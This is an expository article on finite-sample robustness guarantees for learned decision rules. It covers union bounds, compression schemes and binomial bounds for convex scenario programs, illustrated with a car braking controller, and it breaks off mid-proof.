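# Sample-based robustness guarantees for learned algorithms: union bounds over observation subsets and the scenario approach

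## What a finite sample can say about robustness

A sample-based robustness guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that an algorithm fails under a new condition, computed from a finite number of conditions already tried. The algorithms are mostly learned. A procedure fits a decision rule, such as a classifier or controller, to data, and the same data then serve as evidence that the rule works. Learning theory and control engineering each have results on how much such evidence can guarantee. An idea from 1986 connects these results. A few of the observations often determine the whole rule, so the rest can be used to test it.

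Control engineers turned to sampling because classical robustness analysis was too hard. It requires finding the worst behaviour of a system over every admissible value of its uncertain parameters. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, point out that many such problems are NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that stays practical as the problem grows), and that worst-case measures can be quite pessimistic because they overstate the uncertainty. The probabilistic alternative is to draw parameter values at random and check the system on each. This supports a weaker statement about robustness, and we first need to specify exactly how much weaker it is.

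### The terms, for a braking controller

One example of a learned algorithm is a controller that decides when and how hard a car brakes for an obstacle. An *observation* z is one independent draw of the conditions the car may face: friction, slope, tyre wear, load, speed and distance to the obstacle. N is the number of observations drawn. Control engineers call observations scenarios. *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) includes recordings of a car on different tyres and roads among its examples. The *decision* is whatever the learning procedure returns from the data, here the controller's parameters.

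The *robustness margin* is the amount by which a decision meets its requirement under one condition. For the car, it can be the distance in metres between the bumper and the obstacle once the car has stopped, with any overshoot counted as negative. The *estimated robustness value* is the smallest margin over the N observations. If the closest of a thousand stops left 0.8 metres, that value is 0.8 metres.

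The *violation probability*, or risk, V is the probability that a new observation breaks the requirement. When the claim concerns the estimated robustness value, V is instead the probability that the new observation's margin falls below that value. If that value is 0.8 metres, every collision also counts as a stop with less than 0.8 metres to spare, so a limit on the probability of such stops also limits the probability of collisions. Engineers cannot compute V because they do not know how often each condition occurs, so they claim that V is at most some *violation level* ε. The *confidence parameter* β is the probability, over the draw of the N observations, that this claim is false. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) keeps this set-up, defining V as the probability of sampling a condition to which the decision is not robust. Notation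 varies, and many authors write δ for β.

### Worst case, probability mass, success rate

People who call the controller robust may be referring to its worst-case margin, the smallest over all conditions that could occur. The estimated robustness value is the minimum over only a thousand of those conditions, so it can equal or overstate the worst-case margin but never understate it. The engineers cannot tell from the data how large the overstatement is. Suppose that black ice under worn tyres gives a margin of −20 metres and makes up one condition in ten thousand. A thousand draws miss it with probability 0.9999^1000, about 90%, and the engineers then report their estimate of 0.8 metres. To bound the worst-case margin, they would need to know something more, such as how fast the margin can change between similar conditions.

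In a more modest sense, robustness means that performance falls below the reported minimum in few conditions. A sample can bound the probability of those conditions, however bad performance is in them. The black ice, for example, adds 0.0001 to that probability whether the car overshoots by 20 metres or by 200. In *Modulating Robustness in Control Design*, Garatti and Campi (2013) explain that a designer can get a better performance value by accepting a lower probability that it holds.

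Others mean the average success rate, which is the share of conditions under which the car stops in time. A test set estimates this rate directly, even if some trials fail. With three collisions in a thousand trials, the estimated success rate is 99.7%, while the estimated robustness value is negative. The success rate doesn't measure how narrowly the car avoided a collision in the successful trials.

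### A decision fixed before sampling

Suppose the engineers freeze the controller and only then draw N conditions. If V exceeds ε, each draw passes with probability 1 − V, which is less than 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all N pass is

(1 − V)^N < (1 − ε)^N.

A controller with too high a violation probability therefore earns a clean record with probability below (1 − ε)^N. Setting this quantity equal to β and solving for ε gives

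ε = 1 − β^(1/N), or roughly ln(1/β)/N.

For N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, ln(1/β) = 13.8, so ε = 1 − e^(−0.0138) = 0.0137, or about 1.4%. If the car stops without a collision in all 1000 sampled conditions, we can claim that it collides under at most 1.4% of conditions. The probability of drawing a sample that leads to a false claim is at most one in a million.

Much higher confidence requires relatively few extra observations, but a much lower violation level requires many. Tightening β from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles ε, to 2.7%, and relaxing it to 5% reduces ε to 0.3%. To claim a violation level of 0.1% at the original confidence, the engineers need 13,809 observations. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) makes the same point about confidence in its field, where sample sizes grow only with the logarithm of 1/β.

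The same formula applies to the probability mass below the estimated robustness value, and it is exact when the margin has a continuous distribution. Let F(r) be the probability that the frozen controller has a margin of at most r. If F is continuous, then F(margin), the margin's rank within the whole population of conditions, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The mass below the sample minimum is then the smallest of N independent uniform numbers. It exceeds ε when all N of them do, which has probability (1 − ε)^N.

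Chen and Zhou also treat distributions with jumps, where the equality becomes an inequality and the guarantee still holds. They conclude that N ≥ ln(1/β)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds under every distribution. So no proof that uses the same information can improve on the 1.4%. The sample size goes back to Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the theorem for the largest value of a cost, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

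The exact distribution also shows that most of the 1.4% comes from requiring near-certainty. The mass below the minimum of a thousand draws has a mean of 1/1001, or about 0.1%, and a median of 0.07%. In a typical sample, the true mass is therefore about a twentieth of the 1.4% that the engineers can safely claim.

### Two layers of probability, and one distribution

V and β are both probabilities, but V concerns the next road, while β concerns the whole sample of a thousand roads that the engineers happened to get. In lecture slides, Calafiore (2016) defines a "bad" event consisting of all the samples of size N that lead to a violation probability above ε, and bounds its probability. The engineers have only one sample and cannot tell whether it is bad. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an everyday example of a bad sample, in which a visitor to an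 island where 70% of the papayas are tasty happens to taste only bad ones and concludes that all papayas are bad.

A frozen controller has a fixed V, which is either above 1.37% or not, and β limits how often the routine of testing and certifying would pass a controller that is above it. β is not the probability that a particular certified controller is unsafe. That probability also depends on how many unsafe controllers come up for testing, and the bound assumes nothing about that. A tiny β does not make ε tiny. A controller with V at 1.37% that meets a hundred independent conditions has a 75% chance of failing at least once.

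Both layers require the observations to be independent draws from one distribution, and the next road to come from that distribution too. The bound is *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds for any distribution. Campi and colleagues assume that the distribution exists but that the decision-maker does not know it. They call the independence assumption limiting and suggest ways to come closer to satisfying it, such as cutting a long record into independent episodes, or using forecast errors when the raw measurements depend on one another.

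The car example shows what happens when the assumption fails. If the log contains every condition ten times, the engineers have 100 independent observations instead of 1000, and ε rises from 1.4% to 12.9%. If they sampled only in summer, V applies only to summer conditions, whatever β they choose. When the samples come from a computer model, someone has to choose the distribution. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu ask which choice makes the resulting probability meaningful when the engineer knows only the range of each parameter, and they defend the uniform distribution using two worst-case criteria. This may be a sensible convention, but a uniform distribution over friction coefficients doesn't reflect how often drivers meet ice.

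### When the same data chose the decision

Suppose the controller is no longer fixed in advance but chosen using the thousand observations. An extreme learning procedure stores them all in a table. Its controller brakes correctly when the current conditions exactly match a stored entry, and otherwise does nothing. It passes all thousand observations, with the same estimated robustness value as perfect braking. But friction and speed vary continuously, so a new condition matches a stored one with probability zero. If every condition requires braking, then V = 1.

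The derivation multiplies the pass probabilities of one controller over N independent draws to get the factor (1 − ε)^N. This step fails for the memorizing procedure because it returns a different controller for every sample. That controller always passes the sample it was built from, so a perfect record occurs with probability 1 and is no evidence of robustness. If we fix the controller memorized from one sample and test it on a second, it fails every time, as expected from the formula for a fixed decision.

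Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David discuss the same rule as a classifier of papayas. It repeats the stored label for any papaya in its table and labels all others "not tasty". In their example half of all papayas are tasty, so the rule has no errors on the training data and a true error of one half. They concede that the rule looks artificial, but set an exercise showing that an ordinary kind of model includes it. The polynomial −∏‖x − x_i‖², taken over the tasty papayas in the sample, is zero at those papayas and negative everywhere else. Predicting "tasty" when the polynomial is at least zero gives the memorizing rule, so a learner that minimizes training error over polynomials of any degree can return it.

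Ordinary optimization produces a milder form of the problem. Optimizing an objective subject to the sampled constraints pushes the decision to their boundary, where a new constraint can easily exclude it. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with a solution that satisfies all five sampled constraints but violates a new one with probability 20%.

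Holding back some observations for testing restores the fixed-decision bound in full. Campi and colleagues object that this uses many data points for testing that could have gone into the design. Whether the same data can be used for both depends on how much freedom the learner had.

### A finite list of candidates

The simplest case in which the data may both choose and certify is a list of M candidate controllers written down before anyone sees the data. Call a candidate bad if its violation probability exceeds ε. The engineers can go wrong only if at least one bad candidate passes all N observations. Each bad candidate does so with probability below (1 − ε)^N, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*, and it gives

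probability of a false claim ≤ M(1 − ε)^N.

Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives ε = 1 − (β/M)^(1/N), or about ln(M/β)/N. Alamo and colleagues prove a version that also allows a given number of failures in the sample, and they apply it to a grid of controller gains (adjustable constants). If each gain takes a fixed number of settings, M is the product of those numbers. For ten settings per gain, N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, the results are as follows:

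| Gains to tune | Candidates M | Violation level ε |
|---|---|---|
| none (frozen controller) | 1 | 1.37% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.60% |
| 3 | 1000 | 2.05% |
| 6 | 10^6 | 2.73% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 3.62% |

The engineers can search ten billion controllers on the same thousand observations with less than a threefold increase in ε. The increase is necessary because a controller can pass by luck. Among a million candidates that each have a violation probability of 1.37%, one on average will pass all thousand observations, and a search for controllers with no observed violations will find it.

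The bound holds however the learner picks among the passing candidates, because it covers all of them at once. Campi and colleagues imagine an "evil oracle" who sees the data and recommends a bad candidate whenever one has passed. With two candidates, each certified at β = 1/1000, the oracle can do this with probability at most 2/1000. The same argument applies to the estimated robustness value. The engineers may choose the controller with the largest sample minimum, and the probability mass below that minimum stays under the ε in the table.

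The shares of β need not be equal, and the list of candidates need not be complete at the start, provided that each new candidate is tested on fresh observations. Alamo and colleagues analyse a loop in which engineers test a design, repair it and test again. If the k-th test gets the fraction 6/(π²k²) of β, the fractions add up to 1 over an unlimited number of rounds. At ε = 1% and β = 10^-6, the first round then takes 1432 observations and the tenth takes 1892. Reusing observations between rounds would break the independence that the calculation depends on.

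For sizeable learned algorithms, the bound is weak because M, the number of candidates, is very large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe that a finite list is a fairly mild restriction, since all C++ programs of up to 10^9 bits form one, but the bound for that list at ε = 1% requires some 70 billion observations. Rounding real numbers to 64 bits, which they also mention, makes any parametric family finite. Ten gains stored this way allow 2^640 controllers, and a thousand observations then give ε = 37%. With a hundred gains, the same number of observations gives ε = 98.8%, which is worthless.

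Much of this penalty arises because the union bound counts nearly identical controllers separately. Two controllers that differ in the last bit of one gain fail on practically the same roads, so nearly the same samples would mislead the engineers about both, but the sum still includes a full term for each. With real-valued gains, the number of terms is infinite. The compression argument of 1986 replaces the number of possible decisions with the number of small subsets of observations that could have produced the decision, which is finite for a sample of a thousand.

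## Compression schemes and the union bound over subsets (1986–2005)

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed how to apply the union bound to infinite families of binary classifiers. They counted the ways a family can label the sampled points, so classifiers that agree on the whole sample count only once. For example, there are infinitely many intervals on a line, each labelling the points inside it positive and all others negative. On 1000 distinct points they produce only 500,501 labellings, because the positive points, if any, are always consecutive.

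How fast this count grows with the sample size depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, restate the general result that a family of VC dimension d labels N points in at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d) ways, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N.

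A union bound over labellings needs one more step. Two intervals can agree on the sample and disagree between the sampled points, so a single labelling covers classifiers with different violation probabilities. The proof therefore imagines a "ghost sample" of N further observations. A classifier with a high V that passed the real sample would probably fail on some of the ghost sample, and the family has only finitely many labellings of all 2N points. A simple form of the resulting bound appears in Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor (2005), in *PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification*:

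ε = (2/N)(d log₂(2eN/d) + log₂(2/β)).

For N = 1000, β = 10^-6 and a VC dimension of 10, this gives 22.4%. To use it, the engineers have to fix the family of decisions in advance and know its VC dimension.

### Rebuilding a decision from a few observations

In their unpublished manuscript *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (1986), Littlestone and Warmuth counted subsets of observations instead. They had noticed that many known learning algorithms specify their result by a fixed number of sampled points. To learn an upright rectangle in the plane, for example, an algorithm can return the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive points. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of those points determine it, however many others there are.

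A *compression scheme* consists of two rules, both fixed before sampling. The first selects d of the N observations, called the compression set (Littlestone and Warmuth call it the "kernel"). The second turns any d observations into a decision, and the decision it builds from the compression set must pass all N observations. The decision need not come from a family named in advance, and the observations can be real numbers of unlimited precision. Floyd and Warmuth point out that this differs from ordinary data compression. Four points kept from a sample of 1,000 can be enough to recover the labels of the other 996, but not the points themselves.

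The second rule is often the learning procedure run again. If the engineers retrain the braking controller on ten of their thousand observations and get exactly the same controller, those ten are a compression set. Graepel and colleagues give the support vector machine as an example. This classifier separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and retraining it on only its support vectors (the observations that determine the gap) returns the same classifier. They also explain that the relevance vector machine is not a compression scheme, because its final formula uses only a few of the observations but those few are not enough to reconstruct it.

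### The bound, line by line

Suppose that the procedure always returns a decision that passes all N observations, and that d of them always suffice to rebuild it. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that

probability that V > ε ≤ C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

The proof has four steps.

1. Fix a set I of d positions in the sample, say the first ten, before looking at any data. Let x(I) be the decision that the reconstruction rule builds from the observations in those positions. The other N − d observations are independent of x(I).
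2. Once the d observations are known, x(I) is a fixed decision. If its V exceeds ε, the other N − d observations all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−d), as for the frozen controller. Averaging over the possible values of the d observations leaves this limit unchanged. So the event "x(I) has V > ε and passes every observation outside I" has probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d).
3. The decision that the procedure actually returns is x(I) for some I, and it passes every observation. If its V exceeds ε, the event in step 2 has occurred for at least one I.
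4. There are C(N,d) possible sets I. By the union bound, the probability that the event occurs for at least one of them is at most C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

The unselected observations can't be treated as an ordinary test set after step 2, because the selection rule depends on all the data and may leave an observation out precisely because the decision handles it well. In the rectangle example, the positive points left out of the compression set lie inside the rectangle by construction, so classifying them correctly is not by itself evidence that the rectangle is accurate. The proof avoids this problem by applying step 2 to every set of d positions, whether or not the rule would have selected it, and then taking a union bound over all of these sets in step 4.

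The argument also covers the estimated robustness value, the smallest margin in the sample. For a fixed I, the probability mass below the smallest margin of x(I) on the other N − d observations exceeds ε with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d), as for any decision fixed before sampling. The minimum over all N observations is no higher, so no more mass lies below it. The same ε therefore limits the probability that a new road gives a margin below the reported 0.8 metres. This version of the argument holds even when the decision fails on some observations, although the reported minimum is then negative.

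### An interval determined by two points

Suppose a tyre grips well enough between two unknown temperatures. Each observation is a randomly drawn temperature with a label for whether the tyre gripped. The learner returns the smallest interval that contains every observed temperature at which the tyre gripped, and predicts a loss of grip everywhere else. It makes no errors on the sample, because its interval lies inside the true one and so contains no temperature at which the tyre lost grip. V is the probability that the learner mislabels a new temperature.

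The lowest and highest positive temperatures form the compression set, so d = 2. Choose two positions in advance, say 17 and 402, and build the interval from those observations alone. If this interval has V > ε, it labels the other 998 observations correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^998. A sample of a thousand contains 499,500 pairs, so the learner returns an interval with V > ε with probability at most

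499,500 × (1 − ε)^998.

Setting this equal to 10^-6 gives ε = 2.66%, compared with 1.37% for an interval fixed before sampling. If a sample contains fewer than two positives, the compression set has one member or none. Floyd and Warmuth cover these cases by adding the terms for all sizes from 0 to d. Here the extra terms raise ε by about two millionths.

Littlestone and Warmuth illustrate the advantage over a finite list with a simpler interval, whose lower end is known to be 0, so that a single point determines it. If the computer stores the upper end in 64 bits, there are 2^64 candidates, and the finite-list bound requires 5789 observations for ε = 1% at β = 10^-6. The compression bound requires 2139, regardless of the number of bits.

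### The price of not knowing which ten

For the braking controller with ten retained observations, C(1000,10) is about 2.6 × 10^23. Setting the bound equal to β and solving gives

ε = 1 − exp(−[ln C(N,d) + ln(1/β)]/(N − d)) = 1 − exp(−(53.9 + 13.8)/990) = 6.6%.

If the engineers had named the ten observations before sampling, the other 990 would have been a test set, with ε = 1.4%. The compression bound is 5.2 percentage points higher, at 6.6%, because it lets them select the ten afterwards. This is still far below the 98.8% obtained by counting controllers with a hundred gains stored in 64 bits each. The compression bound also stays at 6.6% for any number of gains, provided that ten observations determine them all.

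The price is approximately d ln(eN/d), which is an upper limit on ln C(N,d) and equals 56.1 in this case. It therefore grows slightly more slowly than d itself:

| Retained observations d | Subsets C(1000,d) | Violation level ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 499,500 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 6.6% |
| 50 | 9.5 × 10^84 | 19.8% |
| 100 | 6.4 × 10^139 | 31.1% |

*A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023) identifies the need for very strong compression as the main limitation of these methods. The table supports this, since the certificate allows failure under almost a third of conditions even when only a tenth of the data determines the decision. A controller that memorizes its sample needs all thousand observations, which leaves none to test it, so the bound is 1.

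More data lower ε if the compression set stays small. With N = 10,000 and d = 10, ε falls to 0.9%. To reach 1% with the same d, the bound requires about 8,900 observations. Littlestone and Warmuth derived an explicit sample-size formula from the bound, but it is much looser and requires about 33,200, partly because it grows like d ln d. Floyd and Warmuth replaced it with a formula that grows in proportion to d.

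The term that the union bound adds resembles the one in the VC bound, with the size of the compression set in place of the VC dimension. Graepel and colleagues remark that the two bounds look almost alike apart from their constants, and that the unselected observations serve as the ghost sample. The compression set size often equals the VC dimension, as it does for intervals (2) and upright rectangles (4). But Littlestone and Warmuth mention half-planes, which have VC dimension 3 and a scheme that retains two points. They asked whether every family of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme of bounded size. Moran and Yehudayoff, in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, proved that every such family does, though the size they obtain can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Their result leaves open Floyd and Warmuth's earlier question of whether a size proportional to the VC dimension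 is always possible.

### Where the sum is wasteful

For the tyre interval we can compare the bound with the exact answer. Assume that temperatures have a continuous distribution and that the true interval has probability above ε. V is then the total probability of two gaps, one at each end, between the true interval and the learned one. The chance that the sample leaves gaps of at least s and t at the two ends is (1 − s − t)^N. Two neighbouring gaps among N uniform random numbers follow the same formula, so V exceeds ε exactly as often as at most one of N such numbers falls below ε:

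(1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1).

Setting this equal to 10^-6 gives ε = 1.66%. Choosing the interval from the data actually raises ε by 0.3 percentage points over a fixed interval, whereas the subset bound adds 1.3.

The bound is loose because of step 2, which uses the factor (1 − ε)^998 for every pair. That factor is the chance that an interval with V just above ε passes the other observations. An interval drawn through two arbitrary positive observations usually misses much more of the true range and has almost no chance of passing. Overlap between events, the usual source of looseness in a union bound, contributes little here because in any sample with at least two positives, only one pair gives an interval that contains all of them. At ε = 1.66% the bound is 0.029 and the true probability is one in a million, so the bound is about 29,000 times too large. It overstates ε by a smaller factor,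 but only because (1 − ε)^998 falls so quickly as ε grows.

Overlap matters in other problems, such as when repeated observations allow several subsets to produce the same decision. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) compares the subset bound with newer ones for N = 500 and finds it significantly looser. The newer bounds require an assumption that the 1986 proof does not need, about how added observations affect the decision.

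### Additional information and the order of the observations

Sometimes the retained observations are not enough. Learning a union of several rectangles, for example, also requires knowing which four points belong to which rectangle. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore allow the selection rule to pass on one of Q possible messages, and the bound becomes Q · C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). With d = 0, this is the finite-list bound for Q candidates. In the running case, each additional bit in the message raises ε by less than 0.07 percentage points.

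Some compression schemes must record the order of the observations they keep. The perceptron, an early algorithm for separating two classes with a plane, goes through the observations one at a time and changes its plane only after a mistake. If we rerun it on only the observations it got wrong, in the same order, it returns the same plane, but in a different order it may not. Graepel and colleagues therefore count N^d sequences instead of C(N,d) subsets.

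The perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, whatever the dimension of the data. Here R is the largest distance of an observation from the origin, and γ is the largest distance that a separating plane through the origin can keep from all observations. If γ is a third of R, the perceptron makes at most nine mistakes. For N = 1000, their bound then gives ε = 8.4%, including the increase needed because the number of mistakes is not fixed in advance.

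### Compression sets of any size

So far the engineers have had to name d before sampling. If they only discover afterwards that ten observations are enough, they need a guarantee for every size at once. Graepel and colleagues divide β equally among the N possible sizes, which adds ln N to the price:

ε = [ln C(N,d) + ln N + ln(1/β)]/(N − d).

In the running case this is 74.7/990, or 7.5%. About a quarter of a percentage point of that comes from replacing 1 − ε with the slightly larger e^(−ε) to simplify the formula. The engineers can search for a small compression set however they like, because the union bound already covers every subset they might find.

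The shares of β can also be unequal. Graepel and colleagues guess in advance the probability p that any one observation will be retained, and give each size d the share C(N,d)p^d(1 − p)^(N−d). The number of subsets then cancels out of the bound. If ten of a thousand observations are retained, a correct guess of p = 1% gives a bound of 7.1%, and a guess of 10% gives 14.3%. Both bounds are valid, provided the engineers choose p before they see the data.

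### Decisions that fail on some observations

The 1986 manuscript also covers decisions that fail on up to l observations. Littlestone and Warmuth add the failures to the compression set, with a message saying which d of the d + l members rebuild the decision. It passes everything outside this larger set, so the earlier proof applies and gives

C(d+l,d) · C(N,d+l) · (1 − ε)^(N−d−l).

Graepel and colleagues leave the failures outside the compression set. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an observed failure rate falls far below the true one, and obtain

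ε = l/(N − d) + √([ln C(N,d) + 2 ln N + ln(1/β)]/(2(N − d))).

The term 2 ln N is needed because d and l are not fixed in advance. The 1986 formula requires fixing both, so for a fair comparison the table below divides β among the same million combinations of d and l in both columns. It again uses N = 1000, d = 10 and β = 10^-6.

| Failures in the sample | Littlestone and Warmuth | Graepel and colleagues |
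|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| 100 | 36.4% | 30.4% |

With few failures, the 2005 bound is much worse because Hoeffding's inequality is a poor estimate for rare events. For a decision with V = 8%, it bounds the probability of no failures by exp(−2(N−d)V²). The exponent is about a sixth as large as that of the exact probability, (1 − V)^(N−d), written as a power of e. With many failures, the 1986 bound is worse because each failure enlarges the subsets it has to count. Graepel and colleagues mention a similar bound by Marchand and Shawe-Taylor from 2001 that avoids the square root but has a harder proof and worse constants.

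Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, still name the 2005 results as the best known without a stability assumption for compression sets of unlimited size and decisions with failures. Later authors assumed stability and removed a logarithmic factor from the bound. Control engineers had meanwhile obtained sharper results for convex optimization, where the few observations that determine the solution are called its support constraints.

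## Exact bounds for convex scenario programs (2005–2010)

A robust controller must meet its requirement under every possible condition, and there are usually infinitely many. For the braking controller, each combination of friction, slope, tyre wear, load, speed and distance places one constraint on the controller's parameters, and the engineers want the best parameters that satisfy all of them. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, explain why this is hard even when each constraint is simple. Checking a grid of conditions soon becomes impractical, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. Ten values for each of the car's six quantities give a million constraints. Other methods replace the infinite set with a finite set of stricter constraints, but they only work if the constraints depend on the uncertain quantities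 in a simple way, and engineers usually can't tell how much performance they lose to the extra strictness.

In the 1950s, Charnes and Cooper had proposed a weaker requirement, finding the best decision whose violation probability is at most ε. This is also hard to do exactly. Campi and Calafiore point out in *Decision making in an uncertain environment* that computing the violation probability of even one candidate requires integrating over all the uncertain quantities. The set of acceptable decisions can also be nonconvex, even when every individual constraint is convex.

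Calafiore and Campi instead draw N constraints at random and find the best decision that satisfies those N. If each constraint is convex, meaning that whenever it allows two decisions it also allows every decision on the straight line between them, this is an ordinary convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of constraints. Control engineers call it a *scenario program*. The remaining question is how often its solution violates the constraints that were not drawn.

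### Maximizing the smallest margin

To apply scenario programs to robustness, write θ for the controller's parameters and margin(θ, z) for its robustness margin under condition z. The engineers solve

maximize γ over θ and γ, subject to margin(θ, z_i) ≥ γ for i = 1, …, N.

For any fixed θ, the largest γ that satisfies all N constraints is the smallest of the N margins. The program therefore finds the controller whose smallest sampled margin is largest, and the optimal γ is that controller's estimated robustness value. V is the probability that a new condition violates the solution, meaning that its margin falls below the optimal γ.

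The program is convex if the margin is a concave function of θ for every z. Concavity means a setting halfway between two others has a margin at least as large as the average of their margins, and similarly for any other weighted average. The margin may depend on z in any way. If the car has to meet several requirements, the engineers can use the smallest of the separate margins, which is still concave.

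The decision variables include γ, so a controller with nine adjustable parameters gives a program with d = 10. The program needs this extra variable because its objective depends on the uncertain conditions. Calafiore and Campi show that if the engineers were minimizing something they knew exactly, such as the cost of a component, d would include only the design parameters.

### Why at most d observations matter

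A support constraint is an observation whose removal changes the solution. With a single parameter θ, we can draw the program with θ on the horizontal axis and γ on the vertical axis. Suppose θ sets how hard the car brakes. Each observation contributes a concave curve that gives the margin for every θ. On a dry road the curve rises as the car brakes harder, while on a wet road it falls once the wheels lock. The allowed points (θ, γ) lie on or below all the curves, and the solution P is the highest such point.

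P typically lies where a rising curve crosses a falling one. If we remove either curve, the solution moves up, so both are support constraints. Removing any of the other 998 changes nothing. P can also be the peak of a single curve, with all the others passing above it, in which case that curve is the only support constraint.

There can't be three support constraints. Suppose that curves 1, 2 and 3 were all support constraints. Removing curve 1 would then allow a point P1 that is higher than P and lies on or below every other curve. Removing curve 2 or curve 3 would allow similar points P2 and P3. A horizontal line just above P crosses the segments from P to P1, P2 and P3 at Q1, Q2 and Q3. The region below a concave curve is convex, so each of these points satisfies every constraint except possibly the one with its own number. All three lie on one line, so one of them lies between the other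 two (or coincides with one of them). Say it is Q2. Both Q1 and Q3 satisfy constraint 2, so by convexity Q2 does as well. Q2 is then an allowed point higher than P, which contradicts the choice of P as the highest.

Calafiore and Campi prove by the same method that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints. They begin with d + 1 points in a space of d − 1 dimensions and reduce the dimension by one at a time until three points lie on a line. The limit doesn't depend on N or on the number of uncertain quantities. If several solutions are equally good, the engineers need a fixed rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one closest to the origin.

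### The bounds of 2005 and 2006

The first bound follows from leaving out one observation at a time. Draw N + 1 observations and solve the program N + 1 times, each time without a different one. If leaving out an observation doesn't change the solution, then the solution already satisfies that observation. So the omitted observation can violate the solution only if it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1, and at most d of them are. The omitted observation plays the part of a new condition, and by symmetry each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. Hence

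E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1),

where E[V] is the average of V over all the samples that the engineers might have drawn. For d = 10 and N = 1000, this is 1.0%.

Calafiore and Campi use Markov's inequality to get a guarantee for a single sample. The probability that V exceeds ε is at most E[V]/ε, so N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 observations are enough to make it at most β. Their example, a linear program with two variables and ε = β = 1%, needs 19,999 observations. The sampled program had an optimal value of −1.5594, compared with −1.5590 for the exact solution under all conditions. But the factor 1/β makes high confidence impractical. With ε = 1%, β = 10^-6 and d = 10, the formula requires a billion observations.

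A year later, Calafiore and Campi (2006) obtained a much better bound in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*. Campi and Garatti restate it as C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d) in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. This is Littlestone and Warmuth's formula from 1986, and it applies because at most d observations are enough to reproduce the solution. In the running case, it again gives 6.6%.

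Campi and Calafiore give an explicit sample size based on the same kind of argument:

N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε) ln(2/ε).

For ε = 1%, β = 10^-4 and d = 10, the bound requires 12,459 observations. Most of these come from the last term, where a logarithm of 1/ε multiplies d.

### The binomial bound

In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved that every convex scenario program with d variables satisfies

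probability that V > ε ≤ Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The sum is the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N independent trials, if each trial fails with probability ε. Optimizing d variables on the data therefore gives the same bound as testing a fixed controller and allowing up to d − 1 failures. If θ is fixed and only γ is chosen, then d = 1 and the sum is (1 − ε)^N, the formula for a decision fixed before sampling. With d = 2, the sum is the exact answer found earlier for the tyre interval.

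For the running case, setting the sum to 10^-6 with N = 1000 and d = 10 gives ε = 3.2%. The engineers can tune nine parameters on a thousand observations, report the smallest margin, and claim that at most 3.2% of new conditions give a smaller one. With ten parameters and γ, the bound is 3.4%. The table compares the 2006 and 2008 bounds for other numbers of variables, again with N = 1000 and β = 10^-6.

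| Variables d | Subset bound (2006) | Binomial bound (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 19.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 15.1% |

With d = 10 and the same confidence, the engineers need 3,260 observations to guarantee ε = 1%, compared with about 8,900 under the subset bound. The advantage grows as ε shrinks. For d = 10 and β = 10^-5, Campi and Garatti list 285 observations against 579 at ε = 10%, and 5,895 against 18,943 at ε = 0.5%.

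They also consider drawing 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown distribution and finding the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three variables (slope, height and width). By the binomial formula, the probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is about one in 100,000. The subset bound for the same event is 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

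### Fully supported programs, where the bound is exact

A program is *fully supported* if it has exactly d support constraints with probability one whenever there are at least d observations. The strip is an example. The smallest disk that contains all the points also has three variables, but it isn't fully supported, because two points that are far apart determine the disk alone if the rest lie near the middle. The program that maximizes γ may or may not be fully supported. With a single parameter, it isn't fully supported if the solution can be the peak of one curve.

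For fully supported programs, the binomial sum is the exact probability that V exceeds ε. Campi and Garatti prove this as follows.

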